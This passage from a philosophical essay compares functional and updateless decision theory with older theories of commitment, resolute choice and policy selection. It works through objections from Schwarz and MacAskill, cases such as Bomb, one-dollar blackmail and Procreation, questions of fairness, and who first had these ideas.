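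One remedy is for the agent to commit to a policy after very little computation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. It isn't clear how much computation the agent should do first. If it commits before it understands the problem, it may choose a bad policy, but if it waits, it may work out the prediction before committing. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several attempts at a solution, along with a post asking whether the problem is fair. It may be unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent reasons and not only on what it would choose. For example, two agents might both take one box, but the predictor might be able to follow the reasoning of only one of them.

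An agent that settles its policy early is being updateless about logical facts, ignoring what it has since calculated as the UDT agent ignores the coin in counterfactual mugging. *Two Major Obstacles* has an example in which this matters. An agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor gives each value a probability of one half. The agent takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large bonus, say $100, provided the predictor thinks it *would have* taken $5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1, which is worth

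½ × $5 + ½ × ($10 + $100) = $57.50

Taking $10 in both cases is worth only $10. But an agent that knows the bit is 0 can't get the bonus, so it takes the $10. The post compares this to poker, and to people who always act as if they have a secret so that nobody can tell when they do.

A UDT agent could go back to its prior and choose the best policy if the bit came from a coin toss. But if the bit is the result of a calculation, the agent needs a prior from before it did the calculation, and that prior has to cover what would follow from the wrong answer as well as the right one. A logical inductor has no such prior, only a sequence of beliefs that improve as it calculates, and nobody has found a way to use its earlier beliefs as the prior.

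Demski's 2026 defence of updatelessness leaves open which mathematical truths the prior should contain. He also regards acts an agent never tries as a continuing problem. If an unlucky prior makes a good act look catastrophic, the agent avoids it and never learns that it is good, so the agent has to explore, find some other safeguard or accept the risk. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied in 2026 don't face the five-and-ten problem, because they search for proofs about what their opponents will do and never compare their own acts.

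### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal in 2018 and later published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Several of them concern the impossible suppositions.

He begins with how mathematicians use them. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that if there were a largest prime, anything derivable from that would hold. But everything is derivable from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then box B would be empty if FDT recommended taking both boxes, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

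Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent when she supposes that her function has a different output. She would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function doesn't have that output. She would then be certain of some claims while rejecting one of their logical consequences, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers FDT, because the theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under supposition. It derives expected-utility maximization from that assumption and other conditions on preference and belief.

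His other question is what stays fixed when the agent supposes a different output for her present problem. Suppose FDT in fact returns one act for that problem and another act for a different problem. If the second output changes along with the first, FDT might recommend an act in the present problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied in part in the paper, where they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only has to ask how things like a prediction would change with her output, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions. People already reason this way reasonably well when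 they notice that someone is predicting them.

The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians who reason from a conjecture don't yet know whether it is true. Once they have a proof, supposing the conjecture false is useful only for deriving contradictions. An FDT agent has to consider what would happen if her function didn't return "one box", even when she is almost certain that it does.

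The graph handles some of the objections better. An agent who intervenes on a graph recalculates only what lies downstream, so she doesn't deduce everything that follows from a falsehood. Her probabilities for the variables can stay coherent, as long as the graph leaves out the arithmetic that would refute her supposition. But someone has to decide which arithmetic to leave out and where to draw the arrows, so the graph doesn't settle Schwarz's question about what stays fixed.

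Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid supposing something impossible by supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in the present problem". That claim is contingent, since agents who choose the act and agents who don't could both exist. He doesn't see why she should hold fixed that she follows FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the output of her *actual* function. To keep predictions in line with acts, she would have to imagine that function giving a different output, which is the impossible supposition again. This objection seems weak for the usual versions of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor studied the agent herself, it would have studied a different kind of agent had she been one, and predicted accordingly.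 The objection works better for a twin on the far side of the universe, who would have been the same even if the agent had been different.

### Older work on impossible suppositions and logical uncertainty

Philosophers discussed counterpossibles long before FDT. On the standard account, which Stalnaker and Lewis developed around 1970, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, as in a counterpossible, there are no such worlds, so the sentence is trivially true whatever C is. The same kind of trivial truth misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

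Many philosophers find this unsatisfactory. Daniel Nolan's 1997 example is that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That seems true, and the claim that they *would* have cared seems false, even though squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible. One response is to add impossible worlds to the account, but we then need to know which impossible worlds are most like ours. FDT needs an answer to the same question. Yudkowsky and Soares take their notion of counterpossibility from Daniel Cohen's 1990 work and cite several later discussions, but they don't adopt a method from any of them.

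Uncertainty about logic has a separate history. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage noted that to comply fully with his theory of probability, someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate it. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year with a more realistic theory, in which a person can be unsure of something that follows from what she already believes. Supporters of UDT use the same kind of example when they replace the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.

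In 1983, Daniel Garber modeled uncertainty about logical facts to explain how scientists can learn from old evidence. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it, so the new discovery was the logical connection between the theory and the orbit. Garber treated "this theory implies that observation" as a basic sentence with its own probability, so a scientist could be unsure of it without being incoherent. The variables for mathematical facts in an FDT agent's graph work in much the same way. In 2004, Gaifman proposed a way to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements for a reasoner with limited resources.

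These theories, like logical induction, describe what someone should believe before she finishes a calculation. They don't cover what would have been true if the calculation had come out differently, which an FDT agent still needs to know even after working out what her function returns.

### Do the older theories of choice need any of this?

Gauthier's agent compares the disposition she has with one she might have had, or a life in which she gave an assurance with one in which she didn't. McClennen's agent compares plans she could adopt. Neither agent has to suppose anything impossible, because Gauthier and McClennen don't treat a choice as the output of a fixed function. The farmer who would return help could have been disposed not to, and her neighbour would then have seen that disposition instead.

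Meacham's rule is closer to FDT but also starts from something contingent, that the agent follows a certain strategy. The evidential version can require dividing by zero if she is initially certain that she won't follow that strategy. It can also mislead her if a gene affects both which strategies people follow and whether they get cancer, since following a strategy may then be bad news about her genes. The causal version avoids this but recommends taking both boxes when the predictor acted before she was born. A logical counterfactual is supposed to give the right answer in both cases, by ignoring the gene and tracking the prediction.

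Hofstadter does seem to need something like logical counterfactuals. His player asks what all twenty players would do if reason recommended defecting, although on his view reason can recommend only one answer. He supports this with the analogy of two schoolchildren doing the same sum, but he doesn't explain how to reason about what would follow if the sum had a different answer.

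## Does a good plan make each act in it rational?

A complete theory of logical counterfactuals would let an FDT agent calculate exactly how a prediction depends on her decision function, but she would still sometimes choose the worse of two options while knowing the outcome of each. Resolute choosers and constrained maximizers do this too, and all of them face the objection that it can be rational to become someone who will act irrationally, but this doesn't make the act rational.

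### Useful madness

Parfit supports the objection with a story he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill him and the children to avoid being caught. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now pointless and gets ready to leave. Meanwhile, the man, still insane, burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

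Taking the drug was rational. On Gauthier's earlier view, burning the manuscripts is rational too, because it comes from a disposition that was good for the man to have. Gauthier replied that the crazy acts did some good, since they convinced the robber. Parfit then added that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing.

Lewis took the same position on nuclear deterrence. According to Parfit, Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier answered that someone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that such policies don't require the acts, because only the intention or disposition does any good and the acts are its "unwelcome side-effects".

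This reply is weaker against FDT. An agent can't have the beneficial disposition and then act differently if a perfect predictor responds to what she will do, so her act isn't merely a side effect of the disposition. But predictors in most of these problems can make mistakes, and FDT's critics ask what the agent should do when the predictor has made one.

### Bomb

The best-known case of this kind comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her, put the bomb in Left only because the simulation took Right, and left a note explaining this. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life,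 and will never face another prediction.

FDT recommends Left. Ex ante, always taking Right costs the agent $100 almost every time, while always taking Left kills her once in 10²⁴ times. Left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding this death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her.

MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic principle that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. But the principle also forbids Parfit's hitchhiker to pay once she is in the city, so someone who thinks she should pay needs a different objection to FDT. Gauthier's 1994 criterion provides one. The hitchhiker who pays is still much better off than if she had never given her word, but an agent who had committed herself to Left would die, when without the commitment she would have lost only $100.

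In replies under the critique, Demski compares the agent to a gambler who has lost a bet despite trillion-trillion-to-one odds of winning. The bet was still a good one, even though she now knows the outcome. This defends the policy, but a gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent can still take Right. The agent is more like a gambler whom nobody can force to pay, so the comparison raises the same question as the hitchhiker case, with much more at stake.

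Another comment under MacAskill's critique points out that the story doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, UDT also recommends Right, because what the agent does on seeing a bomb didn't affect the prediction. If it saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she chooses, and if she is the real person, Left will kill her, so she prefers Right. UDT can't represent this preference, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not to AIs, which don't need selfish preferences of this kind.

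### A one-dollar threat and an unhappy parent

Schwarz gives a less exotic example. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to her again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats, but Schwarz objects that she has already received one, so she can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

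Some defenders of FDT reply that an FDT agent would never be in this position. Schwarz rules out this reply by making the blackmailer extremely reliable but not infallible. However, if ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. At the 0.09% error rate from the mechanical blackmail example, an FDT agent would pay the dollar. So the objection applies only to blackmailers who almost never make mistakes. Schwarz can stipulate such a blackmailer, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

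His other case, Procreation, has no predictor. An agent is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, she might not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children.

The verdict again depends on the payoffs and probabilities. Suppose that not existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life 10 and a happy life 100. If FDT recommended childlessness, she would exist only if her father had failed to follow it, which has probability q. Having children has an expected value of 10 and childlessness 100q, so she has children if q is below 10%.

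Schwarz says that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this problem. Defenders reply that he is comparing people with different kinds of fathers. A CDT agent whose father followed FDT is alive and happy, but one whose father followed CDT would probably never have been born. This reply is reasonable for families in which everyone follows the same theory, but it does less to justify the daughter's choice to have a child, because her own character did nothing to bring about her birth. An engineer who could design only the daughter, after her father had made his choice, would design her to remain childless. FDT's defenders usually argue that an agent benefits from being disposed to act as FDT recommends, but the daughter does not benefit from that disposition here.

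### Which problems are fair?

Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on which situations we count. Schwarz points out that among people who have already received a threat, or who can see a million dollars in the box, those who follow CDT end up with more. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer objects that the one-boxer had more money in front of her, and that a fair comparison would put both in the same circumstances.

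Yudkowsky and Soares define fairness differently. They concede that no decision theory does best in every problem. For example, a predictor could reward only people who always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem meets this definition because its predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason, but the alphabet problem doesn't, since its predictor rewards a method of deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

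Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. It would seem fairer to test the CDT agent against a copy of herself, but they know of no general way to translate a problem from one theory to another. Schwarz adds that their definition doesn't say what kind of dependence on behaviour counts. According to causal decision theorists, even Newcomb's original problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box.

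Newcomb's Revenge also tests the definition. In it, a demon gives the million to people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems that punish an agent for what she would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the Revenge and the original, because the demon rewards a disposition in both. But they do seem to differ, since an agent in the original can get the million by taking one box, whereas nothing she does in the Revenge makes the million more likely. However, an agent who chooses a single policy for every situation has to consider how it does in both problems, so the exclusion suits the version of FDT that chooses acts more than the version that chooses policies.

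An argument from Lewis suggests that FDT's record in fair problems is less impressive than it seems. He imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave a million only for people who make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standards. If people believe him, that choice is good news and therefore rational by those standards, which contradicts the assumption that it is irrational. Evidential decision theorists can therefore never expect such a predictor to reward irrationality as they define it, while causal decision theorists can. The same reasoning applies to FDT when the boxes are opaque. If the predictor rewarded the output that is irrational by FDT's standards, FDT would recommend that output. FDT succeeds there partly because success is measured in the way FDT measures it. *Richness and rationality* also defends Lewis's conclusion that the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" doesn't settle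 the dispute.

Schwarz would rather change what agents want. He would build a CDT agent who cares about other people, so that she cooperates with her twin, and who is proud enough to refuse blackmailers. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours. Schwarz's approach resembles MacIntosh's proposal that a rational agent should change her desires before making a threat. It may be a good way to design an agent, but it leaves open what someone without these desires should do.

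### Should a rational agent need to bind herself?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a rational agent can do without commitment devices. In support, they add that we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test, because a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for predictions not yet made but keep using it for those already made. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this result.

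Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she knows she will take both if she sees the money. McClennen could say the same of the sophisticated Rhoda, who gave up a bonus to choose before learning about her ticket. In both cases, the objection to the theory is that its followers pay to avoid their own later choices.

Gauthier had argued similarly that a theory of rationality shouldn't defeat its own purpose, and Parfit's replies apply to both versions. In an early form of Gauthier's argument, the standard theory of self-interest implies that we should adopt Gauthier's theory instead. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation isn't evidence for anything. For the same reason, CDT's recommendation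 to stop using CDT isn't evidence for FDT.

Parfit also imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that rational acts require being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. The belief would be useful but false. Gauthier agreed that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably call this demon unfair, since it rewards beliefs rather than acts, so their argument depends on a notion of fairness they haven't yet defined.

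They also argue that parents would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on what she will encounter. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes, and he knew what was in them but she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took everything.

MacAskill proposes judging dispositions, rules and acts separately by their causal effects. The best kind of person may then keep promises and refuse blackmailers, although some of her acts are irrational. This is close to Parfit's view. Demski replies that we can also evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. On MacAskill's own approach, "Left" is the best output for the input in Bomb, because it affects what the predictor's simulation does. Taking Left is still the worse act. The agent can't output "Left" without taking Left, so she still needs to know which evaluation to act on.

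### Which arguments need a predictor or a copy?

The argument that an agent does better by being someone who carries out good plans is much older than FDT. Gauthier applied it to people who can partly read one another, and McClennen to a single person whom nobody predicts. FDT adds the claim that the agent's act and the prediction are outputs of the same function. The older theories lack that claim, and their verdicts differ from FDT's, as the following table shows for the three cases. The table assumes that the blackmailer is reliable enough, and that Gauthier's agent had earlier committed herself to FDT's choice where she could.

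| | Resolute agent who planned before any prediction | Gauthier (1994) | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Left | Right | Left |
| $1 blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Procreation | No children | No children | Children |

In the first two rows, the resolute agent reaches FDT's verdict only if her earlier plan has authority over a later self who gains nothing from it. She can't reach that verdict in the third row, because she could not have made a plan before she existed.

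FDT also faces a difficulty that the older theories avoid. MacAskill points out that a predictor may not run anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only that the agent is Scottish. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between nationality and choice as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Demski accepts that taking both boxes may sometimes be the right answer.

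MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both places, but the same function if it means the opposite there. Demski thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which organisms are suffering, but agrees that this is a big challenge for FDT. Gauthier's neighbours only have to judge whether a farmer will return their help, and they can do that without an account of what she computes.

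### Keeping faith with a past self

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to dissolve the dispute. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself against a blackmailer before he makes his threat. Schmied suggests making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory can then keep its usual account of which acts are rational, while "commitment theory" studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, taking Right means spending hours cleaning up glitter. The agent weeps and reaches for Right, but finally takes Left because she won't betray her past self.

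Schmied's account of rationality is Parfit's, applied to a broader disposition. The agent behaves much like McClennen's resolute chooser, but Schmied concedes that carrying out the plan isn't rational, while McClennen thought it was. The great commitment also covers problems the agent has never thought of, whereas McClennen's agent adopts a plan for a particular decision tree.

A CDT agent's commitment doesn't quite reproduce UDT, because she has no causal reason to let it cover predictions that somebody has already made. Schmied replies that nobody has yet predicted people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true of people, but an agent following UDT would also pay in a counterfactual mugging whose coin had landed before she made any commitment.

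Another question is why she should stay loyal once she sees the bomb. If she would rather die than break faith, taking Left is what she most wants, and a CDT agent with her preferences would take it too. If she wouldn't, she faces Gustafsson's question to resolute choosers about what could make her keep to the plan. Schmied doesn't regard the commitment framing as the whole answer. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series of posts that develops it, presents commitment theory as a starting point and argues that the full view also needs metaphysical claims, which it defends.

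## Was policy selection rediscovered?

Philosophers had argued about useful commitments for more than two decades before writers on LessWrong took up similar cases in 2009. Schwarz pointed out the overlap when he refereed the FDT paper in 2018. He wrote that FDT closely resembles Fisher's disposition-based theory and Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, that cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma had motivated both works, and that the paper mentioned neither. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of review.

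### Who credited whom

Yudkowsky and Soares did name Gauthier in the version they posted in October 2017. They wrote that many people had explored ideas "reminiscent of FDT" and listed Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Drescher, Gauthier and an earlier work by Yudkowsky. Their May 2018 version credits these forerunners too. Schwarz may have read a different draft, but his complaint largely holds for the public text, which cites Gauthier's 1994 essay but not his 1986 book, and doesn't cite Fisher. The 1994 essay is an odd choice, because in it Gauthier gave up the view that most resembles FDT.

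Soares and Fallenstein had been more specific about their predecessors. Their abstract calls policy selection and logical counterfactuals "two recent insights", but they also say that policy selection follows Gauthier's 1994 essay. They credit Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne with applying it to an infinite problem, and Meacham with a procedure similar to Dai's. They say that Yudkowsky and Spohn independently discovered the other insight, that an agent should vary the logical output of her algorithm.

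Some of this credit is too generous. Gauthier allowed general policies in 1994, but his main criterion depends on how the agent's actual life has gone. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought that Eve should take every piece of Satan's apple unless she could bind herself. Spohn's agent varies an early decision that causes the prediction, rather than varying the output of a function.

Soares and Fallenstein define a policy as a map from observations to actions, which is what Wald called a decision function. They list Wald among the people who have studied decision theory and cite von Neumann and Morgenstern on preferences, but they don't credit any of the three with the much older idea of choosing a whole strategy.

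| Date | Work | Among the forerunners in the FDT paper? |
|---|---|---|
| 1944, 1950 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern on strategies, Wald on decision functions | No |
| 1983 | Hofstadter on superrationality | No |
| 1986 | Gauthier on constrained maximization | No |
| 1990 | McClennen on resolute choice | No |
| 1994 | Gauthier's revised criterion | Yes |
| 1997 | Piccione and Rubinstein, and their critics, on the absent-minded driver | No |
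| 2004 | Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne on binding | No |
| 2006 | Drescher on transparent boxes | Yes |
| 2009 | Dai's first version of UDT | Yes |
| 2010 | Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from a draft of 2009 | Yes |
| 2012 | Spohn on one-boxing, from a talk of 2003 | Yes |

Citations show what writers had read by the time they published, but not where they got an idea. The origin of Dai's theory is easier to trace because he posted it in stages. After posting UDT1 in August 2009, he read Aumann, Hart and Perry on the absent-minded driver and noticed that UDT agreed with their planning-optimal solution. He posted UDT1.1 in February 2010.

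So Dai knew of an economic precedent before he made UDT select whole policies, but it probably didn't give him the idea. The driver has only one information set, so her problem doesn't show why an agent would need to coordinate its answers to different inputs. Dai made the change to fix a fault in UDT that he had found with his own two-room game.

### What does the agent choose?

Comparing the theories themselves is fairer. Two theories can be alike in the kind of thing the agent chooses, the acts they recommend, their justification or their mathematics, and a precedent in one of these respects may not be a precedent in the others.

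Wald's statistician, McClennen's planner and Meacham's agent all choose a rule that covers everything they might observe. Gauthier's agent chooses a disposition, which settles how she will treat different kinds of partner. Hofstadter's player chooses only a letter, or a probability of sending one. By this test, McClennen is closer to UDT1.1 than FDT's printed rule is, because that rule selects an output for a single observation.

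FDT also differs from Gauthier's and Fisher's theories, which Schwarz accused it of resembling, in whose behaviour the agent imagines changing. Gauthier and Fisher consider the agent's own disposition. As Schwarz points out, an FDT agent supposes that FDT in general recommends an act, and so imagines everyone who has ever followed the theory acting differently. This is why the daughter in his Procreation example takes her father's choice into account.

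An example that Schwarz developed with a reader of his post isolates this difference. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back and convinces him of this story. Before paying him, she worked out whether FDT would tell someone in his position to return the $9. She found that it would, and this amused her so much that she gave him $20. Otherwise she would have given him only $10.

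If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 for returning the money with $10 for keeping it, so he hands over $9 that he could have kept. Alice studied the theory and didn't need to know anything about Fred. Gauthier and McClennen give him no reason to pay, because he promised nothing and had no plan to carry out.

### Which acts do the theories recommend?

The next table shows whether each theory recommends the act that the best ex ante policy requires. From left to right, the acts are paying the driver, drinking the toxin, cooperating with a twin, taking one box, leaving the thousand after seeing that both boxes are full, paying after tails, and carrying out a threat that has failed. The predictors are reliable enough to make each policy the best one. In the fourth column, the agent first hears of Newcomb's problem after the prediction. In the others, she could have planned or committed beforehand,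 though she can't communicate with her twin.

"Open" means the answer depends on something the theory leaves unsettled, and "silent" means the theory doesn't cover the case. The row for Gauthier's 1986 theory includes his view at the time that a rational agent carries out any intention it was rational to form.

| | Hitchhiker | Toxin | Twin dilemma | Newcomb without warning | Transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging | Failed threat |
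|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Gauthier (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier (1994) | Yes | Yes | Silent | Silent | Yes | No | No |
| Cohesive decision theory (evidential) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superrationality | Silent | Silent | Yes | Disputed | Silent | Silent | Silent |
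| Planning-optimality | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| UDT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hitchhiker pays under every theory that covers her case, so this agreement is poor evidence that the theories are closely related. Newcomb's problem is a better test when the agent first learns of it after the prediction has been made. A resolute agent then takes both boxes if she counts only what her plan causes, and one box if she treats her plan as evidence of what was predicted. Gauthier's 1986 theory doesn't settle the case either. An agent who chooses dispositions for their effects has no reason to acquire a disposition to take one box after the prediction, but she might already have had one.

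In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Gauthier's 1994 criterion agrees with FDT. Suppose the agent had sincerely resolved to leave the thousand and now sees the million. Without that resolution, the predictor would probably have left box B empty and she would have had $1,000. With it she gets $1,000,000, so she should carry out the resolution and leave the thousand. In counterfactual mugging, the same comparison implies that she should keep her $100.

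The two disputed cells for resolute choice depend on whether the later self must gain from the plan. The disputed cell for superrationality depends on whether a predictor, who isn't choosing between boxes, counts as a fellow reasoner.

The economists' version of planning-optimality doesn't cover any of these cases, because their driver faces no predictor and no opponent. If we redraw Newcomb's problem so that the agent makes the same choice twice, once inside the predictor's simulation and once in front of the boxes, the best plan is to take one box. But drawing the tree that way assumes that the prediction varies with the agent's choice. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption, and planning-optimality doesn't settle whether it is right.

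Meacham's evidential theory matches UDT and FDT in every column, although it can differ from UDT when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Under his causal version, the agent defects against her twin.

### Do they give the same reasons?

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a problem of the kind Strotz and McClennen studied. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, but she has to go to the gym a few dozen times to get there, and she values each visit she skips at $1,000. If it takes forty visits, going every time is worth $1,000,000 and skipping every time is worth $40,000. A CDT agent always skips, because going today won't make her later selves go. An FDT agent sees no relevant difference between today's decision and next week's, so she expects to make the same choice both times, and goes.

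McClennen's planner also goes, but she does so because she has adopted a plan to go. This difference matters if the visits differ enough to pose different problems. The planner's plan still covers them all, but an agent who follows FDT's published rule can no longer assume that her decisions will match. She would need the policy version to coordinate them, as McClennen's planner does with a plan.

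Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing the mechanical blackmailer on the grounds that "it's advantageous to be *the kind* of agent that makes such decisions". Gauthier defended constrained maximization in nearly the same way. A reader who knew Parfit's reply to Gauthier would want to know why it fails against FDT, and the paper's list of forerunners doesn't explain this.

Yudkowsky and Soares do answer the objection that an FDT agent deludes herself into thinking she controls a mathematical function. This objection hardly arises for the older theories. They reply that a deterministic CDT agent can also perform only one act and has to imagine performing the others, so if imagining a different output is a delusion, imagining a different act is too. This seems a fair reply to the charge of delusion, but it doesn't show which other facts should change along with the output, which is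 what CDT and FDT disagree about.

### Is the mathematics the same?

Under Meacham's rule, UDT1.1 and Wald's Bayes solution, the agent calculates a probability-weighted sum for each whole policy. The three differ in the probability term. In Wald's problems, the decision function does not influence the state of the world. Meacham lets the probability of a world depend on the strategy as evidence or as a cause, and Dai lets it depend on what the algorithm's output implies about other programs.

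In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem, the probability term matters even for an agent who selects whole policies. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI would pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it could never pay.

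An AI that evaluates policies by their causal effects does not rewrite its own code. It reasons that the researcher is studying the old code, so nothing it does now can affect what he finds. If he is going to release the virus anyway, rewriting itself would increase the loss from $100 million to $150 million. If the AI were sure he would release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

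A UDT agent expects the researcher's copy of it to reach the same conclusion it does. It therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher, who predicts this from the old code, leaves the agent alone. Meacham's causal version would apparently also fail here, because even a strategy adopted when the AI was first switched on wouldn't cause the copy to do anything. An author could therefore have discovered policy selection without discovering UDT.

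The idea that an agent's choices are linked to those of her copies also has precedents outside decision theory's discussion of plans. Another reader of Schwarz's post pointed to *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, a 1991 article in *Mind* by the philosopher John Leslie. In Leslie's example, a person who has a perfect clone and kills a bird with a stone ensures that the clone kills one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem, 26 years before the FDT paper.

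Schwarz mentions the philosopher Terry Horgan, who noted that "if you took one box, you would get a million" can be read as true even when the box is empty. On this "backtracking" reading, we imagine the past as it would have had to be for the agent to take one box. Schwarz thinks the ordinary reading, on which the agent would get an empty box, is much more natural unless the predictor is highly reliable.

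Schwarz also shows that FDT isn't just CDT with unusual conditionals of this kind. Several philosophers, including Stalnaker and Joyce, define CDT in terms of what would happen if the agent performed an act. If FDT were about that too, it would be a special case of their theory rather than a rival. But an FDT agent refuses blackmail because of cases in which nobody blackmails her, and in those cases she never performs the act of refusing. She is therefore supposing something about her decision function, not her act. Horgan's reading doesn't involve a supposition about the decision function.

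### Three questions about any decision theory

Part of the dispute over rediscovery comes from treating each theory as a single proposal. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post of 2026, argues that an agent can reject the independence axiom without being irrational or open to exploitation. A sequel to it distinguishes three questions:

- How does the agent score a gamble once she knows the outcomes and their probabilities?
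- When she considers an option, which facts does she imagine changing with it?
- How do her later choices relate to her earlier ones?

We can sort the theories by their answers.

| | Scoring gambles | What varies with the option | Later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | Need not be expected utility | Left open | Carry out the adopted plan |
| Gauthier (1994) | Expected utility | Effects of a commitment | Keep the commitment unless it has left her worse off |
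| Cohesive decision theory | Expected utility | What the strategy causes or is evidence for | Follow the strategy that was best by her initial credences |
| Superrationality | Expected utility | The choices of all the players | Mostly not covered |
| UDT | Expected utility | Everything that depends on the algorithm's output | Follow the policy that is best by the prior |

The answers to one question don't fix the answers to the others. Imagine an updateless version of Rhoda, Buchak's agent who gives unlikely gains less weight, and suppose she values money in proportion to its amount. In a counterfactual mugging with a prize of $250, an ordinary UDT agent values the policy of paying at ½ × $250 − ½ × $100 = $75, so she pays. Rhoda starts from the worst outcome and adds (½)² of the possible gain:

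−$100 + ¼ × $350 = −$12.50

She refuses, although she also chooses a whole policy before taking account of the coin. She would pay only for a prize above $300.

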